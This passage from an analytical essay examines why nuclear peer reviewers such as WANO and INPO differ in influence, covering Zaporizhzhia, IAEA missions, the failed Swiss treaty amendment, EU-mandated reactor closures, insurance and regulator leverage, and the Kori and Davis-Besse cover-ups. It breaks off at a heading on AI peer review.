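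WANO's articles of association, revised in about 2018, may well allow it to remove a member, but it is not publicly known to have suspended or expelled an operator for ignoring a review. INPO, by contrast, has publicly described how it escalates to suspension. Even so, INPO's policy on weak performers is voluntary for the foreign members of WANO's Atlanta centre, which suggests that WANO membership alone does not bind an operator to a recovery plan.

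Expulsion would be an awkward sanction in any case. The operator would lose its peer reviews, the archive of events at other plants and the option of calling in a support team, but it could keep running its reactors. A large company with many plants might hardly notice. A small one with a single weak plant would suffer more, and its plant is the kind that most needs outside review. Expelling the weakest operators would also isolate them. At the Fukushima Prefecture conference in December 2012, Stricker warned of operators, small or large, becoming isolated, and said that safety is only as strong as the weakest operator.

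WANO could instead pass its findings to a body with more power. In September 2012 it signed an agreement with the IAEA to exchange reviewers, coordinate visits and allow the "exchange of some information". This gave the IAEA access to the recommendations WANO sends to all operators after major events. The terms Stricker set out did not include the results of individual peer reviews, and the IAEA had no power to close a plant in any case.

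### Zaporizhzhia

The Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine has six reactors and is the largest nuclear station in Europe. Russian forces seized it in March 2022, while staff of the Ukrainian operator, Energoatom, kept running it. Both Energoatom and the Russian operator, Rosenergoatom, belonged to WANO, so any action against the occupation would have set one member against another.

Ukraine's nuclear plants had belonged to the Moscow centre since WANO began. On 31 March 2022 the Governing Board approved Energoatom's request to move all its plants to the Paris centre, according to Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022). The move was partly planned before the invasion. Energoatom had signed an agreement in 2019 for the Paris centre to take over its peer reviews from 2022, as reported in World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join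 WANO's Paris Centre from 2022*. The regional structure let WANO keep Energoatom as a member without making it work through Moscow.

WANO could do much less at the Zaporizhzhia plant itself. In October 2022, its board warned in a resolution that conditions there either already threatened the operator's ability to work safely or soon could. The board called for "every effort" to prevent interference with the operator and resolved to maintain WANO's unity in supporting the plant. Ingemar Engkvist, WANO's chief executive at the time, said he would have scheduled a peer review immediately under normal conditions. World Nuclear News' *WANO resolution stresses unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia* reported that WANO could not send a team until someone could assure the team's safety.

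WANO's methods all assume that the managers it works with can change how their plant runs. At Zaporizhzhia, Energoatom's managers did not control who entered the plant. That same month, Vladimir Putin issued a decree transferring the plant to Russian control, and Rosenergoatom set up a subsidiary for it. World Nuclear News' *Regulators back Ukraine for Zaporizhzhia ownership* reports that European nuclear regulators called the decree illegal and void. Even a Russian manager who took a WANO recommendation seriously would have had to follow his government's orders, and the disapproval of foreign colleagues would have had little influence by comparison.

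The EUR Association, an industry group that assesses reactor designs against common European requirements, suspended Rosenergoatom's membership on 17 March 2022, according to Energoatom, which had an obvious interest in the decision. WANO kept working with the company, whose head attended WANO's 2024 general meeting in Abu Dhabi, TASS reported. WANO teams still review Russian plants.

WANO's choice is defensible. A suspended association member can no longer help judge reactor designs, which does the public little harm. Suspending Rosenergoatom might have ended WANO's access to every Russian reactor, and probably would not have changed anything at Zaporizhzhia. But other members can see that WANO did not suspend a company even for involvement in the seizure of another member's plant, so a threat to suspend one for a badly run maintenance department would not be very convincing.

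Energoatom announced that three of its Ukrainian plants, South Ukraine, Rivne and Khmelnytskyi, had completed WANO-style self-evaluations at the end of 2025. Zaporizhzhia was not included. Energoatom was due to start using WANO's quarterly monitoring at the three plants in 2026, within the limits of martial law.

The IAEA achieved more than WANO at the occupied Zaporizhzhia plant. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, visited in September 2022, spoke with the presidents of Ukraine and Russia, and kept IAEA staff on the site. He had no power to make either side leave, but he represented an organisation of governments, and both presidents had reason to receive him.

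## When governments did and did not give international safety reviews legal force

The IAEA gained access at Zaporizhzhia, but it sends safety teams only where a government invites them, and an attempt to change this after the Fukushima accident failed. The European Union had more success. It got Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia to shut eight reactors as a condition of membership, and in 2014 it made regular safety reviews a legal duty for its members.

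### Missions by invitation

The IAEA has more formal power than it uses. Its safety standards are mandatory for projects that use materials, equipment or services it supplies, while governments decide whether to apply them elsewhere. Rules from 1960 let the agency send safety inspectors to some of the projects it assisted. In 1976 the agency rewrote the rules, replacing the term "inspections" with "safety missions". *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime* (Washington, 1997) found that the agency had never sent inspectors uninvited.

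The IAEA's Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART) began work in 1982 and carry out six to eight missions a year. Most of the reviewers come from other nuclear plants, as in a WANO review, and a team usually returns after about 18 months. The IAEA reported that operators had resolved or were making satisfactory progress on more than 95% of the issues reviewed in 35 return visits between 2012 and 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*. That is impressive for a reviewer that can't impose penalties, but "satisfactory progress" may fall well short of a repair, and the sample included only plants whose governments had asked for a review. TEPCO also says it acted on every finding it received before 2011, the year of the Fukushima accident.

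The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, applies peer review to governments. Each member state writes a report on how it meets its obligations, presents it at a meeting and answers other members' questions, as IAEA's *CNS Technical Booklet* (2024) describes. *Nuclear Safety* (2010), by the US Congress's auditors at GAO, reported that most of the members that answered its survey thought the convention useful. They particularly valued the duty to set up a strong, independent regulator.

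The convention has no penalty for a government that neglects this duty, as Japan's did in NISA's time. But it is more open than WANO. For the first time, every member had published its national report by the 2017 review meeting, according to World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention*. Outsiders can therefore compare a government's claims with other information, even though the government chooses what to include.

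### A plan for random reviews

In a June 2011 speech published by the IAEA, Yukiya Amano, then the agency's head, proposed that countries with nuclear power consent in advance to a review of any of their plants, including those they had not volunteered. The IAEA would pick plants at random and review one in ten over about three years. Every member state would get the reports, and follow-up teams would check the repairs. The scheme did not require a new treaty because countries would consent to the reviews.

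At that rate, a plant would be reviewed once every thirty years on average, compared with WANO's target at the time of once every six. Amano argued that knowing any plant might be next would still push operators to improve. The stronger argument for the scheme is probably that a government could no longer hide its worst plant from reviewers, and that other governments would read the results.

The IAEA's outside safety advisers, the International Nuclear Safety Group (INSAG), were more cautious. INSAG's *The Fukushima Accident* (2011), a letter to Amano that July, recommended strongly encouraging every country to host reviews and identifying those that had not taken part. The group also suggested that a country's review under the convention could start from what IAEA missions had found there. This would have put the findings before the convention's other members without giving them new legal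 force.

The IAEA's draft plan grew weaker over the summer, dropping the random selection and the 10% target. Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011) reported that one draft still had countries "commit to periodically invite peer reviews", but the next, dated 29 August, only "strongly encouraged" them to do so voluntarily. Less than six months after the accident, a Western diplomat told Reuters that people were less willing to act together as thoughts of Fukushima faded.

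The IAEA's board adopted the plan on 13 September. The United States, India, China and Pakistan had resisted any move towards mandatory outside inspections, according to Dahl, who covered the vote for Reuters. Germany, France, Switzerland, Singapore, Canada and Denmark were disappointed. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Agency's Board Adopts Safety Plan* (2011) quotes Canada's statement that people would see the plan as "a timid response". Switzerland called the plan a considerable step backwards from what many countries had wanted in June.

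AFP's *Post-Fukushima UN 'action plan' approved* (2011) reported that diplomats blamed American pressure above all. The American ambassador, Glyn Davies, argued that countries should first finish assessing their own plants and act on the results. In June, Amano had counted the United States among the countries that accepted the idea of international reviews, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center. So Washington seems to have objected less to the reviews than to being required to host them. It had less to gain from such a requirement than most countries because it already had the NRC and INPO.

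The final plan kept part of INSAG's idea. The IAEA would publish where and when reviews had taken place, so anyone could work out which countries had avoided them, but it would publish the results only if the reviewed country agreed.

### Switzerland's amendment

In December 2013, Switzerland proposed amending the convention itself to require that nuclear plants be designed and built to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that would contaminate land for a long time. Existing plants would have to pursue the same objectives through "appropriate safety improvements". The requirement for existing plants was the most contentious, because more than half of the world's 438 reactors were at least 30 years old.

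In spring 2014, two-thirds of the members voting agreed to hold a conference on Switzerland's proposal to amend the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Two-thirds would also have been enough to adopt it, but the members decided to proceed by consensus, which in practice let any determined opponent block the amendment. The official record, the IAEA's *Diplomatic Conference to consider a Proposal by Switzerland to amend the Convention* (2015), attributes the view that they should proceed by consensus to the working group that prepared the conference.

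The United States lobbied against the proposal, and Russia and Canada also signalled opposition. A senior American official compared it to putting a Ferrari engine into a Volkswagen, according to Dahl, in *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step*. The opponents made three main arguments:

- The amendment would take years to come into force, and some members might never ratify it. Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador and chairman of the talks, warned that a two-tier system would be "a clear loss".
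- Safety was a matter of national sovereignty, as a European diplomat summarised the objection.
- Upgrading old plants could be very expensive. Hans Wanner, head of the Swiss regulator, said that many countries feared this, though he thought the resistance was mainly political.

The point about ratification was partly circular, since American opposition was itself a reason to expect that some countries would not ratify. But it was hard to answer. ENSI, the Swiss regulator, acknowledged afterwards that opponents could have declined to ratify a stricter text. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so the amendment might not have bound the countries whose plants Switzerland most wanted to change.

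On 9 February 2015 the members unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. It sets a similar aim for new plants. For existing ones, it calls for regular safety assessments and timely improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". These principles guide members "as appropriate" and are not legally binding. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* notes that they fall short of Switzerland's original goal of requiring operators to install back-up systems to contain contamination.

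The declaration had the advantage of applying at once, and members agreed to cover it in their next national reports. Switzerland may also have lost less than it seems, because breaking the amendment would have carried no penalty under the convention either. Still, governments with old plants evidently expected a binding amendment to be a burden. A legal duty can give a national regulator, or a campaigner in a national court, grounds to demand an upgrade even if no foreign government enforces it.

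### Eight reactors closed for EU membership

The European Union had already shown that outsiders could close a reactor in another country. The case involved eight Soviet-designed reactors in three countries that had applied to join. Two, at Ignalina in Lithuania, were RBMKs, the same family as Chernobyl's reactors. The other six were early V-230 pressurised-water reactors.

| Reactor | Country | Joined EU | Shut down |
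|---|---|---|---|
| Kozloduy 1 and 2 | Bulgaria | 2007 | 31 December 2002 |
| Kozloduy 3 and 4 | Bulgaria | 2007 | 31 December 2006 |
| Ignalina 1 | Lithuania | 2004 | 31 December 2004 |
| Ignalina 2 | Lithuania | 2004 | 31 December 2009 |
| Bohunice V1, unit 1 | Slovakia | 2004 | 31 December 2006 |
| Bohunice V1, unit 2 | Slovakia | 2004 | 2008 (some accounts give 2009) |

Closing the reactors was a condition of joining the EU, according to the European Court of Auditors (2016). Applicants negotiated one policy area, or chapter, at a time and had to close every chapter before they could join. Bulgaria wanted to run Kozloduy 3 until at least 2008 and Kozloduy 4 until at least 2010. It accepted the EU's shutdown date of 2006, and the two sides could then close the energy chapter, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

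This was a large concession, since Kozloduy as a whole had been producing 44% to 46% of Bulgaria's electricity. In October 2002 the Bulgarian parliament had declared that the country would not close units 3 and 4 until after it joined the EU. BTA's *Bulgaria Agrees to Decommission Kozloduy Units 3, 4* reports that the government accepted a 2006 closure date on condition that EU experts check the reactors and that the EU take the results into account.

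The EU also offered money. Lithuania had negotiated about €500 million in aid for closing two reactors that would otherwise have run until 2014 and 2017, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Europe yes, nuclear no*. EU support for the three countries totaled €2.85 billion from 1999 to 2013, according to the European Parliament. This did not cover the full cost of decommissioning, which the EU's auditors estimated in 2016 would be at least €5.7 billion and could reach €11.4 billion, according to Agence Europe's *Worrying financing delays and deficits in projects to dismantle nuclear power stations*.

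### The dispute over Kozloduy's upgrades

Bulgaria's main objection was that Kozloduy 3 and 4 had become safer since 1991, when they alarmed Western experts. An IAEA team concluded in 2002 that every safety issue from the agency's 1991 review had been addressed at the two units, and that all of them would soon be resolved. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the plant's management put its safety spending between 1991 and 2006 at more than €700 million.

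In 2003, eighteen WANO inspectors spent two weeks at the units and found that they met the necessary international standards, according to the website Eurochicago. That November, eleven EU experts found that Bulgaria had dealt with the issues from their previous review. President Georgi Parvanov had promised to accept the EU experts' verdict even if it went against the reactors, provided they worked on professional grounds. He wanted the EU to drop the closure condition if the verdict was favourable, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

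The EU kept the condition, and Bulgaria shut both units on the day before it joined.

In *European Parliament dismisses call for "flexibility"*, the anti-nuclear group WISE described the inspections as fairly superficial and said they judged only whether the reactors could run safely at the time. The EU considered all eight reactors impossible to upgrade to an acceptable standard. It did not reject every Soviet design, since Slovakia kept two newer and extensively modernised reactors running at Bohunice, as World Nuclear News' *EU accession brings early reactor closures* (2007) notes. The favourable IAEA report compared Kozloduy with plants of similar age, which was not the EU's test, and neither that report nor WANO's approval could settle a question about design.

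Even so, the EU's penalty did not depend on what the reviewers found. Accession is therefore a good example of how to close a reactor, but not of how to get one repaired. An operator that expects to lose its reactor on a fixed date regardless of the findings has little reason, other than safety in the meantime, to spend more on it.

After joining the EU, when it could no longer refuse them entry, Lithuania and Slovakia still shut the four reactors they had agreed to close. Their accession treaty set the closure dates, and changing those dates would have meant reopening the treaty. Both countries were also still receiving aid. *Challenges for Lithuania*, a paper from Lithuania's economy ministry, presents the closure of Ignalina as something the country agreed to in return for adequate financial help.

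Dismantling the closed reactors went less well. The auditors found that EU funding had not created the right incentives to do it on time and at a reasonable cost. Once a country had joined the EU, it had less to lose by delaying.

### Compulsory reviews inside the EU

In July 2014, seven months before the Vienna conference, the EU adopted a nuclear safety directive with much the same aim as the Swiss amendment. New plants must meet its safety objective, and operators of existing plants must make reasonably practicable improvements towards it. Bloomberg reported that American and Russian officials thought applying EU standards everywhere would be divisive. Within the EU, however, governments can pass such a directive by a weighted majority, and it binds even unwilling members without separate ratification, whereas a country could have stayed out of the Swiss amendment.

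The directive also requires a topical peer review at least every six years, starting in 2017. EU countries agree on a safety topic, and each one assesses its own plants. The other countries then review the assessment, while the European Commission, the EU's executive, observes. Each country must publish reports on the outcome and take "appropriate" follow-up measures. The first review covered how operators manage ageing equipment, and the second fire protection.

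If a government does not hold a review or ignores the results, the Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine the government if it disobeys the judgment. Neither the Commission nor the court can order a plant's operator to replace a cable. The national regulator has that power, so a finding has to pass through the government and its regulator before it reaches the operator.

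The Commission could easily prove that a country had skipped a review, but it would find it much harder to prove that a partial repair, or a decision to study the problem further, was not an "appropriate" response. There is no publicly known case of the Commission going to court over a finding from a topical peer review.

There is little evidence that operators act on the findings, and much of it comes from national regulators' own progress reports. Such work can be slow. In an earlier exercise, after Fukushima, EU countries tested their plants against extreme events and reviewed one another's results. Bulgaria drew up an action plan in December 2012, and Kozloduy's operator reported its progress to the national regulator. The regulator was still reporting on that plan almost eleven years later, in October 2023 (BNRA, 2023), though its continued tracking gives the operator some reason to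 carry out the plan.

The EU has also used the IAEA's voluntary system. A 2009 directive already required member states to invite an international review of their regulator at least every ten years. The IAEA can run the same kind of review in France as in Japan, but France is legally required to invite it. European regulators agreed to set up a pool of experts for these reviews, according to the UK government's *IAEA Action Plan UK progress report* (2013).

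### What each target stood to lose

| Arrangement | Who held the sanction | What it could cost the target | Why the target might believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA missions and the convention | Nobody | Embarrassment in front of other governments | There was no penalty to believe in |
| EU accession | The existing EU members | Membership and aid | They could refuse entry, and the closure dates became part of a treaty |
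| The 2014 directive | The Commission and the Court of Justice | Court-ordered fines on the government | The court can fine governments, but nobody has tested this on a review finding |

In 2002 the EU had no authority to shut a Bulgarian reactor, but Bulgaria wanted to join the EU, and every existing member had to agree to admit it. A group of states can therefore impose a penalty without a world government if it controls entry to something valuable.

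The money also helped by lowering the cost of complying. With aid A, the condition becomes C − A < R + pS. In another invented example, closing a reactor early costs a country 900 million, disapproval costs it 5 million, and EU membership is worth 5,000 million. Without aid, the country closes the reactor if it sees more than about an 18% chance that refusing would lose it membership. Aid of 300 million lowers that threshold to about 12%. The applicants probably thought the chance was much higher than either figure, since the talks could not finish without closure dates.

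Switzerland and its allies had nothing comparable to withhold from the United States or Russia, which already had large nuclear industries and did not need Swiss or German permission to run them. The supporters of mandatory reviews could have agreed to inspect one another's plants, but this would have left out the countries that objected.

The IAEA has leverage similar to the EU's, but on a smaller scale, over the projects it supplies. Countries that build their own reactors and buy their own fuel don't need the agency's supplies, and these generally include the countries with the most reactors.

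## Whether the missing regulator explains WANO's weakness

A simple explanation of WANO's weakness is that American operators act on INPO's findings because the NRC can shut their plants, while WANO has no comparable regulator to back it. If this is right, INPO must change operators' behaviour more than WANO does, the NRC must be the main reason, and WANO should be more effective in countries with strong regulators. INPO probably does change behaviour more. But insurance and access to company boards may matter as much as the NRC, and there is almost no evidence on whether operators act on WANO's findings more when their regulators are stronger.

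### What the performance figures can show

INPO's supporters point to how much American plants have improved. *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011) says a typical plant produced 63% of its possible output in the 1980s and 91% by 2011, while automatic shutdowns fell from seven a year to none. Wallace is a former utility executive, so he was partly judging his own industry. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that MIT researchers modelled INPO's effect in 1998 and also credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

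But the NRC regulated the same plants throughout, and it cites the same fall in shutdowns as a sign of safer operation. WANO's members also improved for about 15 years before their gains levelled off. So before-and-after figures can't show how much INPO contributed.

Another approach is to compare countries. The IAEA's *Unplanned Capability Loss Factor* gives the share of possible output that reactors lost unexpectedly, for instance through breakdowns:

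| Country | Reactors | Unplanned loss, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 56 | 0.4% |
| United States | 94 | 0.8% |
| Japan | 14 | 1.2% |
| Romania | 2 | 1.3% |
| United Arab Emirates | 4 | 1.8% |
| South Korea | 26 | 2.2% |
| Canada | 19 | 3.0% |
| Mexico | 2 | 3.8% |
| South Africa | 2 | 6.1% |
| Argentina | 3 | 8.6% |
| United Kingdom | 11 | 9.6% |
| France | 56 | 15.2% |
| All countries | 412 | 4.2% |

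The most useful comparison is among members of WANO's Atlanta centre, because INPO expects only the American members to comply with its policy on weak performers. Romania, the United Arab Emirates, Canada, Mexico, South Africa and Argentina all have operators in the centre, and all lost a larger share of their output than the United States did. We would expect this if INPO's extra authority at home makes a difference. But China, which also has companies in the centre, lost a smaller share than the United States. Most of the other fleets are also so small that one long outage can dominate the figure. Argentina, for example, lost 21.8% in 2022 and only about 2% in each of the next two years.

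Lost output is also a poor measure of safety, because a plant that shuts down to investigate a suspected fault loses output by being careful. France lost the most output in 2022, when EDF took reactors offline to check pipes for cracks. Park Woo-young (2017) studied every reactor that ran between 1970 and 2015 and found that, controlling for improvements in technology, losses from forced shutdowns rose after Chernobyl. Park interprets this to mean that operators had become willing to give up more output for safety.

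Good incident figures can also be misleading. In December 2009, fifteen months before the Fukushima accident, *A Comparison of Japanese and U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Kainou, 2009) found that preventable incidents requiring a shutdown were rarer in Japan than in the United States. Those figures counted ordinary breakdowns, so they did not show that a Japanese plant was unprepared for a tsunami.

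Researchers can't get a better measure from the reviews themselves. In *Challenges and Strategies for the Standardization of WANO Best Practices*, Zhou, Luo and Lee (2026) compare how Japan, China and South Korea use WANO's methods, with the United States as a benchmark. They say it is difficult to establish the effects of WANO's work because operators and reviewers disclose so little about review results.

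The remaining evidence comes from individual cases. INPO told Philadelphia Electric's directors that their executives were the problem, and Wallace lists changes of executive leadership among the results of INPO's pressure. No comparable case involving WANO is public. But outsiders can read INPO's reports on the company's Peach Bottom plant only because the company sent them to the NRC. If WANO had ever helped remove a chief executive, there might be no public record of it.

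Specialists nevertheless tend to agree that INPO is stronger. In *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”*, Blandford and May call INPO "quite effective" and describe WANO's main activity as sharing information. This judgement is based on expert opinion and a few cases, and nobody has measured the difference.

### Seven differences at once

| | INPO | WANO |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | One, the NRC, which receives some INPO data | A different one in each country, with no general right to see review results |
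| Shared liability | Reactor owners share the cost of a large accident under the Price-Anderson Act | No worldwide scheme among members |
| Mutual insurance | NEIL receives INPO's reports | No known insurer with a similar arrangement covering all members |
| Ratings | 1 to 5, disclosed when chief executives meet | 1 to 5, confidential to each operator's chief executive |
| Access to boards | INPO can take a dispute to a member's directors | Reports go to senior management |
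| Countries | One | More than 30 |
| Power to expel | Can suspend a member as a last step | No known use against an operator that ignored a review |

WANO is at a disadvantage in every row, so comparing the two bodies can't show how much of the difference is due to the regulator. Peter Prozesky, then WANO's chief executive, told Nuclear Engineering International in *Building on the past* that peer pressure was a huge part of what made WANO work. INPO also has peer pressure, and it has several ways of adding to it.

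The table also leaves out some differences. In his talk *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), James Ellis, a former head of INPO, explained why other industries had found INPO so hard to copy. He noted that American utilities mostly served separate regions and competed little, used essentially identical technology, and had no trade secrets to protect from reviewers. He also credited a strong industry leader, W. S. Lee of Duke Power, and an ultimatum that made membership compulsory. WANO's members use a wider range of reactor designs, and some compete to sell reactors abroad.

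INPO's early history suggests that a regulator and shared liability were not enough by themselves, and that members also had to decide to let INPO be strict with them. According to Wallace, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, until a review by senior executives led the industry to give it more authority. The NRC and the Price-Anderson Act were both in place throughout those years.

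INPO and the NRC have long relied on each other, which makes their effects even harder to separate. *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that INPO had no legal authority over utilities. But it also found that about 12 times in two years, the NRC had not issued a safety notice of its own because INPO had already alerted the industry. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the NRC had in effect delegated some of its authority over training programmes to INPO.

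### Devanney's case for insurance

Jack Devanney, who writes a newsletter on nuclear power, argues that INPO never needed the NRC. In his account, Three Mile Island made utilities realise that the Price-Anderson Act had turned them into one another's insurers. They founded INPO, though no law required it, and sent experienced plant operators to do the inspections. INPO could enforce its findings, he says, because it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside it. Devanney thinks the NRC "could disappear tomorrow" without plants operating any worse.

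But he also calls INPO a bloated monopoly that the big utilities control and that ignores cost. He would rather have competing inspection firms report to the insurers, as they do in shipping.

Insurance does seem to add pressure. Wallace says INPO's rating affects both a plant's premium and the coverage it can get. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, investors also use the ratings to assess utilities' shares, while WANO has no effective financial incentive to offer. One of Devanney's readers recalled that INPO got a couple of chief executives fired by threatening to withdraw the certification their insurance depended on. He was remembering a book he could no longer find, so this is weak evidence.

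Utilities' liability under Price-Anderson looks too small to explain much of INPO's early strength. As late as 1987, a utility with two reactors could owe at most about as much for another company's accident as one month of the Peach Bottom shutdown cost Philadelphia Electric. A utility could lose far more if an accident elsewhere turned the public against nuclear power, but much of that loss would come from governments closing plants or tightening the rules. WANO's members face that danger too, so it can't explain why INPO is stronger.

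Higher premiums also look like a modest penalty. Devanney says that a plant's INPO dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium. INPO's budget is roughly $1.2 million a year per American reactor. If the premium is about the same, doubling it would cost an operator another $1.2 million a year per reactor, which is little compared with a $30 million repair. A bad rating might also raise the separate premium for property insurance, but no figures are public.

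A refusal to insure a plant would be much more serious. Federal rules make insurance a condition of a reactor's licence, so an operator without cover could not lawfully keep its reactor running. The insurer's strongest threat therefore works partly because the NRC enforces that condition. If insurers replaced the NRC, as Devanney suggests, some public authority would still be needed to stop an uninsured plant.

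The two views also predict different behaviour. If insurance is the main pressure, operators with poor ratings should improve whether or not the NRC is paying attention. If the regulator is the main pressure, the worst operators should put off changes until the NRC acts or seems about to. At Peach Bottom, NEIL had access to INPO's critical reports for more than two years, and little changed until the NRC ordered the shutdown. This counts against insurance being enough on its own. But the insurer's successes may be harder to see, because a utility that quietly improved after a call from its insurer would leave no public record.

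The NRC also required the operator of Fort Calhoun, a plant on the Missouri River in Nebraska, to raise its flood defences to 1,014 feet above sea level. The operator contested this for a time, according to the American Academy. In June 2011 the river reached almost 1,007 feet, about two feet below the top of the existing barriers. The case shows what a regulator can do about a design question that peer reviews barely cover, but it is little evidence of whether operators listen to INPO.

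The NRC's own record gives Devanney a better argument. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) accused the agency of letting major safety problems fester and said many observers thought the industry had captured it. If so, American plants improved a great deal under a regulator that was weak in important respects. But the report also concluded that nobody could trust the industry to regulate itself. Both points can be true if INPO needs the NRC only for occasional drastic action. The NRC, though slow, had been willing to shut Peach Bottom.

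Events in 2026 may provide a better test. The NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified this partly by the industry's strong safety culture. He told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". If Devanney is right, fewer NRC inspections should not weaken INPO, but if the regulator matters more, some operators should begin putting off expensive repairs that INPO has asked for. Any such effect could take years to appear, because the NRC would keep its power to close plants and managers would keep many of their old habits.

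New reactor companies offer some early evidence. By April 2026, only one of the nine companies in an American government programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Aalo's decision about INPO, at least, depends partly on the regulator. Insurers may push such companies towards INPO once they have commercial plants.

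### France, Britain and Canada

If strong regulators made WANO effective, operators in countries that have them should fix more of the problems WANO finds. Nobody has published the figures needed to check this, and the available cases are mostly evidence about other questions.

The upgrades after the Blayais flood in France cost an estimated €110 million, and the regulator checked that EDF carried them out. So French operators spend heavily on safety when a regulator insists. But EDF was responding to a flood at its own plant and to French requirements. There is no public example of the French regulator pressing EDF to correct a WANO finding.

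Britain's regulator sometimes investigated management problems itself. Wahlström and colleagues list its audits of the Dounreay site in 1998 and of British Energy in 1999, and an investigation in 2000 of falsified fuel measurements at Sellafield. They see such reviews partly as the regulator's attempt to regain confidence in a site after a series of events. A regulator that investigates management itself may have less need for a peer reviewer's findings. In that case, strong regulation would make plants safer without making WANO more influential.

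Ontario Hydro, a Canadian utility, is a more awkward case for the theory. In the 1990s it had all its nuclear plants reviewed, and the results led to extended shutdowns at several of them. Wahlström and colleagues class this review as voluntary. An outside critic can therefore prompt a very expensive decision if the people who control the company want to hear the criticism and are prepared to act on it.

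### The concealed blackout at Kori

South Korea's regulator could punish an operator, as it showed in 2012. On 9 February that year, reactor 1 at Kori, near Busan, was shut for refuelling when a worker's mistake cut its outside power. One emergency generator was out of service for maintenance and the other failed to start. The plant had no mains or emergency power for 12 minutes, and the reactor went without cooling for 19. The water leaving the reactor warmed from 37°C to 58°C. Laka's *Loss of shutdown cooling due to station blackout during refueling outage* lists the event at level 2 on the international scale, the same as the Blayais flood.

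The reactor's manager did not report the blackout and deleted the records, according to World Nuclear News' *Safety culture questions after loss of power at Kori 1* (2012). Felgate noted in slides from August 2012 that the manager had hidden the blackout from head office as well as the regulator.

The operator, Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power (KHNP), told the regulator more than a month later. The regulator then ordered KHNP to halt the reactor for an inspection (AFP, *Power cut at reactor in S. Korea stirs criticism*, 2012). KHNP dismissed the manager and faced prosecution for failing to report. Its chief executive also resigned, according to World Nuclear News' *Kim resigns over Kori*.

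KHNP was active in WANO. One of its executives, H. K. Park, had served on the commission that drew up WANO's reforms, which members approved less than four months before the blackout. In June 2012 KHNP invited an IAEA-led team of international experts (IAEA 2012). A survey in May had found that only 23.2% of plant staff responded positively when asked whether safety was the overriding priority in their work. The Korea Post reported that WANO carried out a corporate review at Kori in November 2013, 21 months after the blackout.

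The penalties at Kori were for breaking the law on reporting, so they don't show that the Korean regulator would have punished KHNP for neglecting a WANO recommendation. The prospect of penalties did not deter the manager, who hid the event despite a clear legal duty to disclose it. WANO's reviewers could have done little about a blackout that even KHNP's head office did not know about.

### Candour and enforcement

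A strong regulator could even make peer review worse. If staff expect a reviewer's notes to lead to a shutdown or a prosecution, they have a reason to tell reviewers less. Wahlström and colleagues observe that the possibility of intervention tends to make regulators' own reviews quite formal. At Kori, fear of the regulator may have contributed to the cover-up, though it can't fully explain why the manager also deceived his company.

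Some invented figures illustrate the trade-off. Suppose reviewers learn of 80% of a plant's faults because staff speak freely, and the operator fixes 40% of the faults they record. It then fixes 32% of all its faults. Now suppose an enforcer makes the operator fix 90% of the recorded faults, but fear makes staff say less. If reviewers still learn of 50% of the faults, the operator fixes 45% of them all. If reviewers learn of only 30%, it fixes 27%, which is fewer than without the enforcer. In this example, the enforcer helps as long as reviewers learn of more than roughly 36% of the faults.

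The real percentages are unknown. The closest evidence is the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Mutual Impact of Nuclear Regulatory Bodies and License Holders* (2024), which draws on nearly 50 interviews with experienced people at regulators and operators in 13 countries. The interviewees described the best relationships as open, respectful and cooperative, with a shared interest in learning. The agency recommends that regulators encourage operators to take responsibility for safety, but give firmer instructions when an operator isn't mature enough for that. The interviews record what insiders believe, and they concern openness with regulators rather than with peer reviewers. Still, they suggest that how a regulator uses its power affects how much operators disclose.

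INPO reduces the conflict by keeping its reports private and giving a company the first chance to tell the NRC about a breach. An operator that admits a problem and deals with it has less to fear than one that ignores it. Blandford and May favour a similar balance, with private criticism and public performance results.

Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, had a serious failure even though a regulator, an insurer and a peer reviewer could all put pressure on it. In 2002 workers found that corrosion had eaten a hole the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel. In places, only a three-eighths-inch steel liner remained of a lid about six inches thick. Prosecutors later charged two former employees and a contractor with hiding evidence from the NRC. The American Academy calls the episode a failure of the operator, the NRC and INPO alike. The outside bodies could not press the plant to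 fix a fault they had not recognised.

### An enforcer for ignored findings

WANO's members already have regulators, some of which have closed plants or kept them closed for years. But WANO has no one ready to act when an operator ignores its findings. Blandford and May consider a strong, independent regulator necessary but not sufficient for safety, and the same is probably true for a peer reviewer's leverage. A regulator can enforce its own rules strictly without ever learning what WANO has recommended.

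Instead of a regulator, the enforcer could be an insurer that withdraws cover, a board that replaces its executives or a lender that refuses to finance an unsafe design. Blandford and May give the example of a European development bank that would not fund older Chernobyl-type reactors, though they think financial pressure still has to work alongside a regulator.

This narrower claim fits Japan, where a much stronger regulator after 2012 did not visibly strengthen peer review. WANO's members could also test the claim's prediction that giving a national regulator more power should do little for WANO's influence unless the regulator, or someone else with power over the operator, learns which serious findings the operator has left uncorrected.

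## AI peer review in 2026 and who can act on its findings

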